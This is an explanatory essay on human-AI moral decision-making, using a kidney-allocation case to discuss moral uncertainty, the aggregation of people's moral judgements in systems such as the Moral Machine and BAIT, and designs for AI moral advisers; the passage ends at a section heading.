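A lottery shows the limits of judging a decision only by whether the procedure was fair. Suppose one patient would gain 20 years from a kidney and another would gain six months. The hospital tosses a coin, which treats both patients equally, and the second patient gets the kidney. Many people would say the procedure was fair but the decision was bad. By this standard, a coin toss also does as well as any doctor, program or team.

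### The same team under different standards

Suppose a doctor, a program, and the two working together each decide the same 100 contested cases. The table shows how many of each one's decisions pass two of the tests.

| Test | Doctor | Program | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor still endorses the decision after reflection | 80 | 70 | 88 |
| Most of those affected accept the decision | 60 | 75 | 70 |

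The team achieves complementarity on the first test but not on the second, though its decisions are the same. "The team judges better" is therefore an incomplete claim without a stated standard. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers discussing AI in general talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody, which makes it harder to avoid asking whose they are.

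### Choosing without knowing which moral view is right

A doctor who cannot settle on a standard, or on a value for waiting time, still has to give the kidney to someone. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose a method for such decisions. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option according to a particular moral view. The person multiplies the choiceworthiness of an option on each view by their confidence in that view, and adds up the results:

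*EC*(*A*) = *p*₁ × *CW*₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × *CW*₂(*A*) + …

Here *EC*(*A*) is the expected choiceworthiness of option *A*, *p*₁ is the person's confidence in the first view, and *CW*₁(*A*) is how choiceworthy *A* is on that view.

Suppose someone has 60 per cent confidence in a moral view on which an act scores 2 and 40 per cent confidence in one on which it scores −10. Weighted by confidence, the scores sum to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8. If not acting scores 0 on both views, the person should not act, even though the act is more likely to be right than wrong.

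A simpler rule would be to follow the view one finds most probable. MacAskill and colleagues reject this partly because its recommendation depends on how people count views. Suppose the person learns that the 60 per cent view comes in two versions, which agree about this act and differ on an unrelated matter, and gives each 30 per cent. The 40 per cent view is now the most probable, so the rule recommends a different act although nothing relevant has changed.

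They argue that moral uncertainty resembles other kinds of uncertainty. Someone may wonder whether eating chicken is wrong and not know whether their doubt is about what chickens can feel or about which feelings matter morally. It would be strange if the right way to decide depended on which doubt it was.

The method works well for the kidney. Suppose the doctor is 60 per cent confident that a year of waiting is worth one year of gained life, and 40 per cent confident that it is worth two. On the first view, A is 1 point ahead (14 against 13). On the second, B is 2 points ahead (18 against 16). A's average lead, weighted by the doctor's confidence in each view, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B should get the kidney by a narrow margin.

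### Whether the units can be compared

The kidney calculation assumes that both views measure choiceworthiness in the same unit, years of gained life. Critics object that most moral views share no unit. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by ten would not change its ranking of the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so its advice would stay the same. In the earlier example, dividing the condemning view's numbers by ten turns −10 into −1 and raises the total from −2.8 to +0.8, which makes the act the better choice. The total changes sign when the condemning view's number is −3.

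Even closely related moral views can be hard to compare in a common unit. Utilitarians count every extra year of life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to extra years for people who have had fewer. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that gives someone nine more years, and a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length in years. For a person of 16, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For a person of 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54. The ratio is 9 to 1 in the first case and about 17 to 1 in the second, so neither case settles how to convert one view's units into the other's.

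One reply to the objection is that some comparisons between moral views are easy. Two views can agree completely about how to treat people and differ only on whether animals count, as in the kidney example, and then the value of a human life provides a shared unit. People also make such comparisons in ordinary speech, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. These cases show that the objection sometimes fails, but they don't help with views that have little in common.

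The second reply, for those views, comes from MacAskill and colleagues, who suggest rescaling each view's numbers so that every view has the same spread across the available options. Each view then has influence in proportion to the person's confidence in it. They call this variance voting and offer it as a reasonable way to act, without claiming that it shows how the views really compare.

Rescaling has a large effect on the first example. With only two options, acting and not acting, it gives the favoured option +1 and the other −1 on each view. Acting then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and wins. Whenever there are two options, variance voting picks the one more probably right and ignores the strength of each view's objection, which is what made the original method attractive.

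A third option can make the choice of method less important. Suppose a milder version of the act scores 1.8 on the view in favour and −1 on the view against. It has the highest total both with the original numbers (0.68) and after rescaling (about 0.59). Looking for a compromise that does not score very badly on any view may therefore be more useful than arguing about units, and a machine could help by generating many options. Some decisions allow no such compromise, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

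A human-AI team could be scored on whether its choices follow from the person's stated confidence in each moral view. But nobody could check whether that confidence is calibrated, because there is no record of how often moral views held with 60 per cent confidence turn out to be true.

### Moral choices without feedback

The lack of an agreed correct answer also makes it harder for people to learn, because they rarely get the kind of feedback on moral choices that seemed to help human-AI teams in the studies Berger and colleagues reviewed. Five years after the transplant, the hospital will know whether patient A is still alive, but it still won't know how much B's three extra years of waiting should have counted.

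Other signals exist, such as a doctor's regret, a family's appeal or patients' complaints that a rule ignores them, but they are hard to interpret. If B receives the kidney and dies within a year, the doctor may regret the choice even though the forecast was sound and the weighing reasonable. If B does well, the doctor may never think about the choice again.

Without feedback, neither the doctor nor the hospital can easily detect overreliance. Someone who follows a program's wrong diagnosis may eventually find out, but someone who adopts the weight it gives to waiting time may never come across a reason to doubt it. A team that learns from its records will therefore get better at forecasting survival, but not at weighing survival against waiting time. As the forecasts improve, people may come to trust the program's weighing too, although its record doesn't support that trust.

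## Systems that learn and combine people's moral judgements

No record shows how much a year of waiting should count, but a designer can ask people and build their answers into a program. The program estimates what that particular group would say about a case they have never seen, rather than working out what is right.

Most of these systems are built in the same way. Researchers choose the features that vary between cases, such as years of life gained and years waited. They show people pairs of invented cases, ask which they would choose, and look for the feature weights that best reproduce those choices. They then combine different people's judgements by a rule such as voting or averaging, a step known as aggregation. Researchers can apply the finished model to any new case with the same features.

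### Votes on accidents that have not happened

The largest experiment of this kind used the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should kill. The groups contain up to 20 kinds of character, such as a pregnant woman or a dog, who may be passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or not. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could decide such cases.

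Their model gives every outcome a score. It multiplies each feature by the weight a person puts on it, adds up the results, and includes some random variation because people do not always answer the same way. If *β* is the person's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the features of two outcomes, then

*P*(person prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability, using the bell curve. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent. The researchers estimated a set of weights for each of the 1.3 million people, then averaged them. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

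The researchers report an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for choices between two outcomes and 95.1 per cent for choices among ten. These figures measure how often the averaged list picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models. They show that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models fit the people, each of whom had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with ten features, compared with 23 in the real model, models based on 30 answers per person picked the right group winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

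Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*, object that the Moral Machine treats the most popular answer as the ethical one without justifying this. Noothigattu and colleagues claim less. They call their system's decisions "credible" and would use it only when the car cannot avoid the accident and the law does not settle what to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that they never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one. But designers who let a car act on the popular answer are still treating it as a good enough basis for a decision that can kill someone, whatever they call it.

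Noothigattu and colleagues expect careless answers to cancel out across a large population. This is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most people share. They acknowledge that some features, such as gender and profession, are contentious. Designers can leave out the features they distrust, but the model then no longer describes what people think, and the designers have made a moral judgement of their own.

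### Ties between kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets give the same number, and the program has to pick one. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's judgements to break these ties.

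The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came top, though the researchers had given it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs. They chose the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in 6 per cent.

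From these choices the researchers calculated a score *p* for each patient type, such that

*P*(people choose *i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The top patient has a score of 1 and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.236, so the formula predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first over the second. This does not mean that the first patient's life is worth four times as much, because nearly everyone may prefer one option to another by a small margin, as Noothigattu and colleagues argue. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry and tried scores that kept the patients in the same order but made the gaps tiny and equal. The results hardly changed, because the program used the scores only to break ties.

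In simulations of five years of matching, the program using the public's scores matched about 62 per cent of pairs, the same as the original program. But it matched pairs with the top type of patient nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, since the others usually found a swap either way.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, partly because the people judging should first be told the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. A person who ranks that patient lower may care less about people who have had cancer, or may expect the patient to die sooner. Medical evidence can be used to check the second belief, but the score does not separate the two reasons.

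### A panel of doctors in one formula

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) applies the recipe to small groups of experts. In *BAIT*, ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) tested it on doctors' decision to recommend either surgery or comfort care for very premature babies with a severe bowel disease. Without surgery these babies die, but up to half die around the time of the operation and most survivors have lasting problems.

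Four specialists chose 14 relevant factors, and 15 doctors then judged 35 invented babies. The researchers fitted a logistic model, which adds up the weights of the factors and turns the total into a probability:

*P*(surgery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the parents favour surgery over comfort care, the score rises by 2.15, which multiplies the odds of a recommendation to operate by about 8.6. For a new case, the program might predict that 18 per cent of the experts would recommend surgery, with colours showing which factors raised or lowered the figure. On the invented cases, its predictions were off by 4.5 percentage points on average.

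The same method can be applied to the kidney case. Suppose a hospital's panel has judged enough pairs of patients to give a weight of 0.3 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each year waited. Patient A would gain four more years than B but has waited three fewer, so A's score relative to B is

4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.3

and the predicted share of the panel that would choose A is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43 per cent. The weights imply that a year of waiting is worth 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, years of gained life. That is above the 4/3 at which B overtakes A.

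### What 43 per cent should mean to a doctor

The figure is a forecast of what colleagues would say, and the hospital can check it by asking them. It is not the probability that A *should* get the kidney. To work that out, the doctor would need to know how often colleagues are right about such questions. Suppose 100 doctors split 43 for A and 57 for B, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Starting from even odds, B would then be 94 per cent likely to be the right choice. If each were right half the time, the split would not be evidence for either choice. If some shared bias made each right only 45 per cent of the time, A would be 94 per cent likely to be the right choice. Nobody can tell which of these cases applies, because there are no known right answers to check the doctors' judgements against.

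The 43 per cent could mean that 43 doctors in 100 firmly favour A, or that all 100 are torn and would each choose A 43 per cent of the time. The percentage also depends on how consistent the panel's choices are. If both weights were twice as large, a year of waiting would still be worth 1.67 years of life, but the predicted share for A would fall to 35 per cent.

It is also not obvious that a system should advise an action whenever most experts would take it. In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) ran BAIT on the records of 40 babies with the bowel disease, 20 who had surgery and 20 who received comfort care. They used one model based on 17 experts from the babies' own hospital in Groningen and another based on 62 experts from across the Netherlands. For the babies who received comfort care, the national model's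 median output was that 67.5 per cent of experts would operate. To match the doctors' decisions, the researchers had to set the cut-off for advising surgery at 76 per cent in the local model and 89 per cent in the national one. The models then agreed with the doctors in 85 and 80 per cent of cases, respectively. Agreement would probably be lower for new patients, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same 40 babies.

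Many of the mismatches involved the parents. In all three cases where a baby had surgery against the advice of both models, the parents wanted it. BAIT estimates what doctors would recommend, but parents also take part in the decision, so a model can describe the doctors well and still predict the outcome badly. Verhoeven and colleagues also say that a mismatch does not necessarily count against the model, because the decision may be worth reconsidering.

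ten Broeke and colleagues call BAIT descriptive. A hospital's guidelines say what a doctor should do, and BAIT adds what the panel would do. For the doctor with one kidney, the most useful part may be the breakdown by factor. A doctor who favours A learns that many colleagues would agree, and that most of the others would give more weight to waiting. That is a reason to think again about waiting time, and perhaps to talk to one of them. It is not a reason to switch because 57 is more than 43.

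Doctors under pressure may not use it so carefully. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built a version for intensive care from the choices of 36 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals. In their example, the screen shows a doctor that only 9 per cent of colleagues would continue life support. They warn that the tool may reinforce majority opinions, and hope that showing a percentage instead of a recommendation will reduce the effect. In a master's thesis, *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, Vierhout (2024) argues that relying on BAIT could make moral decisions conservative, especially if doctors also use it to justify them.

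This could get worse if the model is updated with each real choice that doctors make, as ten Broeke and colleagues suggest. If some doctors follow the majority shown on the screen, their choices will enter the model as new support for it, and the majority will grow without anyone having found a new reason. Recording each doctor's answer before the screen shows the panel's, and updating the model only with those answers, would avoid this loop.

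### Answers that change from day to day

All these systems assume that a person would answer the same question the same way on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients across sessions, shuffling the order of the patients and their features.

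In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three pairs that divided them. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

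The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two linear models of the same person on different days agreed on 83 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed on almost as many, 78 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to about 60 answers, since models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 per cent.

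Defenders of the method can reply that the formulas already allow for random variation, which cancels out when researchers average over many people or many days. This is a good answer for a policy that will cover thousands of cases, but a weaker one for a single hard case, where people waver most and a doctor is most likely to want advice. A survey that asks each question once also cannot separate wavering from disagreement, which is why the 43 per cent was ambiguous. Asking some questions again a week later would help. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions does not always solve the problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the success of this approach depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the model's assumptions about them hold.

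### Thresholds, rankings and second thoughts

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per year or per child cannot express. One participant cared whether a patient had children, but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible for one child or two. Another looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. A third gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

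Suppose a doctor ignores differences in waiting time of less than five years but decides by waiting time when the difference is larger. This doctor chooses A, since B has waited only three years longer, but would choose B if the difference were six. In a model with a fixed weight per year, the effect of waiting time grows steadily instead of jumping at five years, so the model will mispredict the doctor's choices on both sides of the threshold.

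Designers can fix some of this. BAIT can give a factor different weights at different levels. In the study of premature babies, moving from 24 to 26 weeks of pregnancy added 1.66 to the score, and moving from 26 to 28 added only 0.20. Boerstler and colleagues used a more flexible method that can represent thresholds, and it predicted individuals' answers with about 89 per cent accuracy. But flexible models need more answers from each person and are often harder to explain to a doctor. Keswani and colleagues want a model to predict people's verdicts and also to reach them the way people do, so that people can examine its reasons.

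Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then started to see them as a sign of quality of life. A statistical model would treat the two answers as inconsistent data and settle somewhere between them. But if the person had noticed something relevant, the later answer was a correction, and the model should drop the earlier one. Choices alone do not show whether a changed answer is a correction or noise. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but they do show that a careful person's judgements can look like noise.

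### How the combining rule changes the result

Even if the models of individuals were perfect, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose three committee members think a year of waiting is worth 1, 1 and 3 years of gained life. Two of the three values are below 4/3, the value at which A and B tie, so a majority vote gives the kidney to A. The average is 5/3, so averaging gives it to B.

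Noothigattu and colleagues prove that every voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions will accept the same winner, once a single model of a suitable kind represents the whole society. This doesn't remove the problem, because their system builds that model by averaging the weights, so the disputed choice is made before the theorem applies. Averaging also gives some people more influence than others, because someone who follows a strict rule gets larger weights in their model than someone who wavers.

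The rule for combining judgements matters most to minorities. If 70 people care only about life gained and 30 care only about waiting time, the 30 lose every case on which the groups disagree under majority voting. If the groups' weights are averaged instead, life gained gets a weight of 0.7 and waiting time 0.3, so the 30 win when the difference in waiting time is large enough relative to the difference in life gained. If the differences in years gained and years waited are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, that happens in about 21 per cent of disagreements, which is less than their 30 per cent share of the group. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds the same shortfall with averaging of this kind, and finds that it grows as the two groups' views move further apart.

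A hospital could give the minority its exact share by drawing one person's model at random for each case, but it might then treat two identical patients differently because of the draw. It could instead exempt some protections from the vote, such as the rule that reserves rare matches for patients who can accept few kidneys. Someone other than the voters would then have to decide which protections to exempt.

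A different problem arises when a group votes on its reasons as well as its conclusions. Suppose all three committee members agree that B should get the kidney if and only if two things are true: the hospital caused B's long wait by losing a referral letter, and a patient wronged in this way should go first.

| | Hospital caused the wait | Wronged patients go first | B gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
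| **Member 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects what follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. A system that learned from the members' choices would recommend A, while one that learned and applied their principles would recommend B. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it has to accept any consistent set of opinions and treat all members alike and all propositions alike.

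In this example the committee can resolve its inconsistency, because whether the hospital lost the letter is a matter of fact. If the records show that it did, the third member switches to B and the majority is consistent again. A system that stored only the final choices could not show that checking this fact could change the decision. When the members disagree about two principles, however, records cannot settle the disagreement, and the group has to decide whether to vote on reasons or on results.

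### Choices or reasons

Researchers at the Hybrid Intelligence Centre have tried to include people's reasons from the start. Enrico Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, a method for identifying the values that matter in a particular debate. Standard lists of human values are very general, so Axies starts from what people have written about the topic. Language software selects opinions for annotators to read, and the annotators name the values they find and merge their lists. In a test published in 2021, six annotators produced lists for two topics, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 other people judged the values to be specific to the topic, understandable, and consistent between annotators.

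A list of values does not show which ones matter most to each person. In 2022, Luciano Siebert, Liscio and colleagues estimated individuals' priorities using data from a large survey on energy policy, in which people chose between options and explained their choices in writing. When a person's choices and explanation pointed to different values, the researchers gave priority to the explanation, assuming that if someone has deliberated about a choice, the values behind it should appear in their reasons. Dealing with these conflicts explicitly improved the estimates.

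The BAIT researchers make nearly the opposite assumption, that people are bad at explaining their moral decisions and reveal more by choosing. Their intensive-care study partly supports this. Doctors said beforehand that the expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. Thoral and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have discounted these forecasts because they are so unreliable. Neither assumption is safe in general. When someone's choices conflict with their stated reasons, perhaps the best response is to ask them about it, which a system can easily do but a finished model of their weights cannot.

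### Drafting a statement that a group accepts

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, keeps people involved for longer. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the statement.

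The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. Successful statements included dissenting views while still following the majority, and the main results held in a representative sample of the British public. The preference was modest, and the human mediators were other participants paid to do well, so the comparison provides little evidence about professional mediators.

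A later essay by Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explains that it is hard for a process to include very many people, let them deliberate properly and give them equal influence all at once. A program that can read every opinion and answer every criticism might ease this trade-off. Unlike the Moral Machine system, it also lets people object to the result after their judgements have been combined.

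The experiments measure acceptance, one of the four standards by which a moral answer might count as good. But people can accept a statement because of how it is worded. The members of a transplant committee might all endorse the statement that waiting time and expected benefit both matter and that no patient should be forgotten, yet still disagree about whether A or B should have the kidney. A useful test would therefore ask the members to decide some actual cases before and after they agree on a statement, and check whether their decisions moved closer together.

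## AI as an adviser in a person's moral reasoning

A moral adviser helps one person make a decision, such as a doctor choosing which of two patients should get a kidney, whereas the Habermas Machine helps a group write a statement its members can accept. Researchers have proposed four kinds of adviser. One gives a verdict, another works out what the person's own principles require, a third only asks questions, and with the fourth, the person and the system examine their reasons together. The more of the reasoning an adviser does, the harder it is to tell whether the doctor has reasoned better or just followed its advice.

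### Advisers that give a verdict

The best-known program built for this is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements that people had made about everyday situations. A user describes an act and gets a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". This format suits acts that nearly everyone would condemn or accept, but it works poorly for the kidney case. The doctor could ask about giving the kidney to patient A, who would gain 12 years of life and has waited 2, and then ask the same about patient B, who would gain 8 years and has waited 5. Delphi might answer "it's okay" both times.

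A general chatbot can compare the two patients and give reasons for its recommendation. It might recommend A because A would gain four more years of life. The doctor can check that reason, but the recommendation also implies that a year of waiting is worth less than 4/3 years of gained life, which the chatbot may not mention.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call an arrangement "exhaustive" when the machine makes the moral decision and people carry it out. They point out that designers would have to build in some moral theory, and people disagree about which one is right. Offering a separate machine for each theory would not settle the disagreement, because the machines would reach conflicting decisions. They also expect such a machine to stop moral progress, since one built in the nineteenth century would have preserved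 that century's views on slavery and the role of women. This last objection is strong against a machine that nobody may question, but weaker against a chatbot, because its makers revise it often and it can produce arguments against its own verdict on request.

Another of Lara and Deckers's arguments is now outdated. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look like mussels. If the animals spoke to him as he put them in the pot, he might be moved to spare them. Lara and Deckers expected a computer to treat the animals as mussels, because it could only apply features that somebody had specified in advance. A current chatbot given this story would very probably recognise that the speech is important. It might not understand why speech matters, but that makes little difference to a doctor who only wants to know if a relevant fact has been overlooked.

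### Advisers that apply the person's own principles

People often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the waste from a particular bin goes. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would help people meet those standards. The person supplies the moral principles, and the software gathers the facts and finds the option that best fits the principles.

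Giubilini and Savulescu base their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no stake in the outcome, and is dispassionate and consistent. They keep the impartiality and consistency but let each user choose the values, so the advice always has the form "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do this". A user who cannot state any principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from the answers. BAIT does much the same with the answers of a panel of doctors.

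Suppose the doctor believes that a year of waiting is worth a year and a half of gained life. Patient A then scores 15 and patient B 15.5, so the adviser would recommend B, provided that weight is right. At a weight of 1.3, A would lead 14.6 to 14.5. A good adviser of this kind would also show the doctor how small these margins are.

The advice can be checked in one respect, because the recommendation either follows from the principles or does not. People also seem more willing to accept a machine in this role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans at upholding moral rules that somebody else had already settled. The participants assumed that an AI has no ulterior motives. Ranking patients by agreed weights is this sort of task, but choosing the weights is not.

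Lara and Deckers object that the user is still too passive. The doctor doesn't need to understand how the recommendation follows from the principles, and would decide no better than before if the software stopped working. The adviser also never questions the principles, so a doctor who enters a prejudice gets consistent advice based on it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values change often and that people may not be aware of all of them. A profile from last year could therefore lead to advice based on a view the doctor no longer holds. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this, since their adviser could suggest moral criteria the user had not considered. But it would do this during setup, and a busy doctor may never reopen the profile.

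### Advisers that only ask questions

Lara and Deckers prefer an adviser modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs without giving them a conclusion. The person answers first. The program then checks the facts behind the answer, asks what the key words in it mean, looks for faulty logic, and compares the judgement with common opinion and with debates in ethics. It can also warn the person about tiredness or hunger. The person makes the final decision, and the program can help to carry it out. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later developed the idea into a proposed chatbot called SocrAI.

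Suppose the doctor says that A should have the kidney. The adviser might ask how reliable the forecasts of 12 and 8 years are, and whether "benefit" means any years of life or only years in good health. It might ask why the doctor last month chose the patient who had waited longer. It might also mention that the doctor has been on duty for 14 hours and ask if the choice can wait until morning, but it would never recommend a patient.

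Teachers used simpler programs like this long before chatbots. One presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and insisted on the right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart and his doctor, lawyer and mother. From time to time the program asked them whether Cowart's wish should prevail, and then showed them material that might make them reconsider.

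However, questions can also steer people. A doctor who has to answer three questions about waiting time and none about survival will probably think more about waiting. *AI Moral Enhancement* similarly argues that the check against ethical debates brings in moral content while presenting it as neutral knowledge. Suppose that after a session with the adviser, 30 doctors in 100 move from A to B and 2 move from B to A. The counts would be the same whether the adviser had corrected a common oversight or pushed the doctors towards B.

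### Reflective hybrid intelligence

In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) want the person and the system to examine their reasons together. They start from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit. They use the "wide" version, which adds background theories, meaning scientific and philosophical knowledge relevant to those principles and judgements.

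Jonker and colleagues turn this method into a four-step cycle borrowed from computer systems that manage themselves. The person and the system share a store of knowledge that contains moral principles, past judgements and background theories. They *monitor* decisions against it, and either can raise a problem. They *analyse* the problem by explaining it to each other, *plan* a change and *execute* it, and then watch the effects. The system keeps a log of the reasons, and the person must agree to any change. The original cycle was meant to relieve people of managing computers, but in this version people are an essential part of it.

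The main example is an imagined extension of the Pocket Negotiator, a program that helps people to bargain. The user wants a deal that is fair to a poorer opponent and chooses the principle that whoever needs more should get more. Suppose each side scores a deal from 0 to 1, and the user offers one worth 0.4 to the user and 0.8 to the opponent. The opponent turns it down, and the system reports that the opponent's own bids point towards equal shares, such as 0.6 each. After talking to the opponent, the user realises that the generous offer hurt the opponent's pride, and adds a side job for the opponent to do. If the job lowers the opponent's score by 0.1 and raises the user's by 0.3, each side gets 0.7, which satisfies both ideas of fairness and beats the equal split. The system detects the pattern in the bids, and the user works out the reason for it and thinks of the job.

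In the kidney case, the store might contain the doctor's principle that a year of waiting is worth one year of gained life, which puts A first by 14 to 13. But the system finds that last month the doctor chose a patient who would gain 9 years and had waited 6 over one who would gain 15 and had waited 2. That choice makes sense only if a year of waiting is worth more than 1.5 years of gained life, which would put B first. The doctor remembers that the hospital had caused last month's patient's long wait by losing a referral letter, and proposes a new principle that waiting counts double when the hospital is to blame. The system tests this principle on the doctor's other decisions and prompts the doctor to check whether the hospital caused any of B's wait. B leads by 18 to 14 if the hospital caused all five years, and A stays first if it caused none.

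A doctor could also invent an exception like this to excuse a choice made for worse reasons. Testing the exception on other cases gives some protection, because a principle that fits one awkward decision but contradicts many others is probably an excuse. The system can also steer the doctor by reporting some conflicts and not others, just as a person can steer someone by choosing which questions to ask.

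Jonker and colleagues have designed the extended negotiator but have not tested it with users. They acknowledge that people may stop paying attention if a system rarely raises a moral problem, and that it is hard to express values precisely enough for a program to monitor them. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a more recent attempt to base an adviser on reflective equilibrium, using several language models that work together.

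### Can a personal adviser mend an institution?

*Moral Reflection with AI Necessary or Redundant?* (2022), a two-page paper from the first HHAI conference, questions whether AI moral advisers are useful. Supporters hope these advisers will help people extend their concern to problems such as climate change and the refugee crisis. The paper argues that such problems are institutional and political, so helping individuals to reflect may not solve them.

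The objection applies to the kidney case too. Suppose a hospital loses more referral letters from poor districts than from rich ones. An excellent adviser could help a doctor choose carefully between the patients on the list, but there would still be only one kidney, and some patients would still join the list late or never reach it.

One reply is that institutions change when people inside them notice a fault and can prove it. If a reflective system logged a lost letter in 12 of the 40 hardest decisions, the hospital's managers would have evidence that no single doctor could collect. *AI Moral Enhancement* similarly treats moral engagement as a system of people and technology in which people improve through dialogue with others. This reply works best when the adviser serves a committee that can change the rules, because an app on one doctor's phone has much less effect on the hospital. There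 is also a risk that managers will buy an adviser because it is easier than repairing the referral system.

### Proposed benefits and harms

*The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) reviews 45 publications on such systems and identifies four proposed benefits for individuals and three proposed harms to society. The table gives an example of how each might appear in the kidney case.

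| Proposed effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Better deliberation | The doctor considers the lost letter, which they would otherwise have missed |
| Stronger motivation | The doctor takes the trouble to reopen a case that seemed settled |
| Greater autonomy | The choice fits the weight the doctor really gives to waiting |
| Better action | The doctor carries out the decision without delay |
| Loss of moral skill | The doctor weighs cases worse when the adviser is offline |
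| Restricted moral progress | Nobody questions the weight for waiting any more |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody can properly answer to the patient who went without |

Poszler and Lange expect the balance to depend on whether a system guides a person through the process of thinking or steers them towards an outcome. The questioning adviser and reflective hybrid intelligence are systems of the first kind, and Delphi is of the second. An adviser that applies the user's principles is closer to the second kind, because it gives the user a finished recommendation. Most experiments so far have tested advice that favours a particular outcome.

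### How far advice moves people's answers

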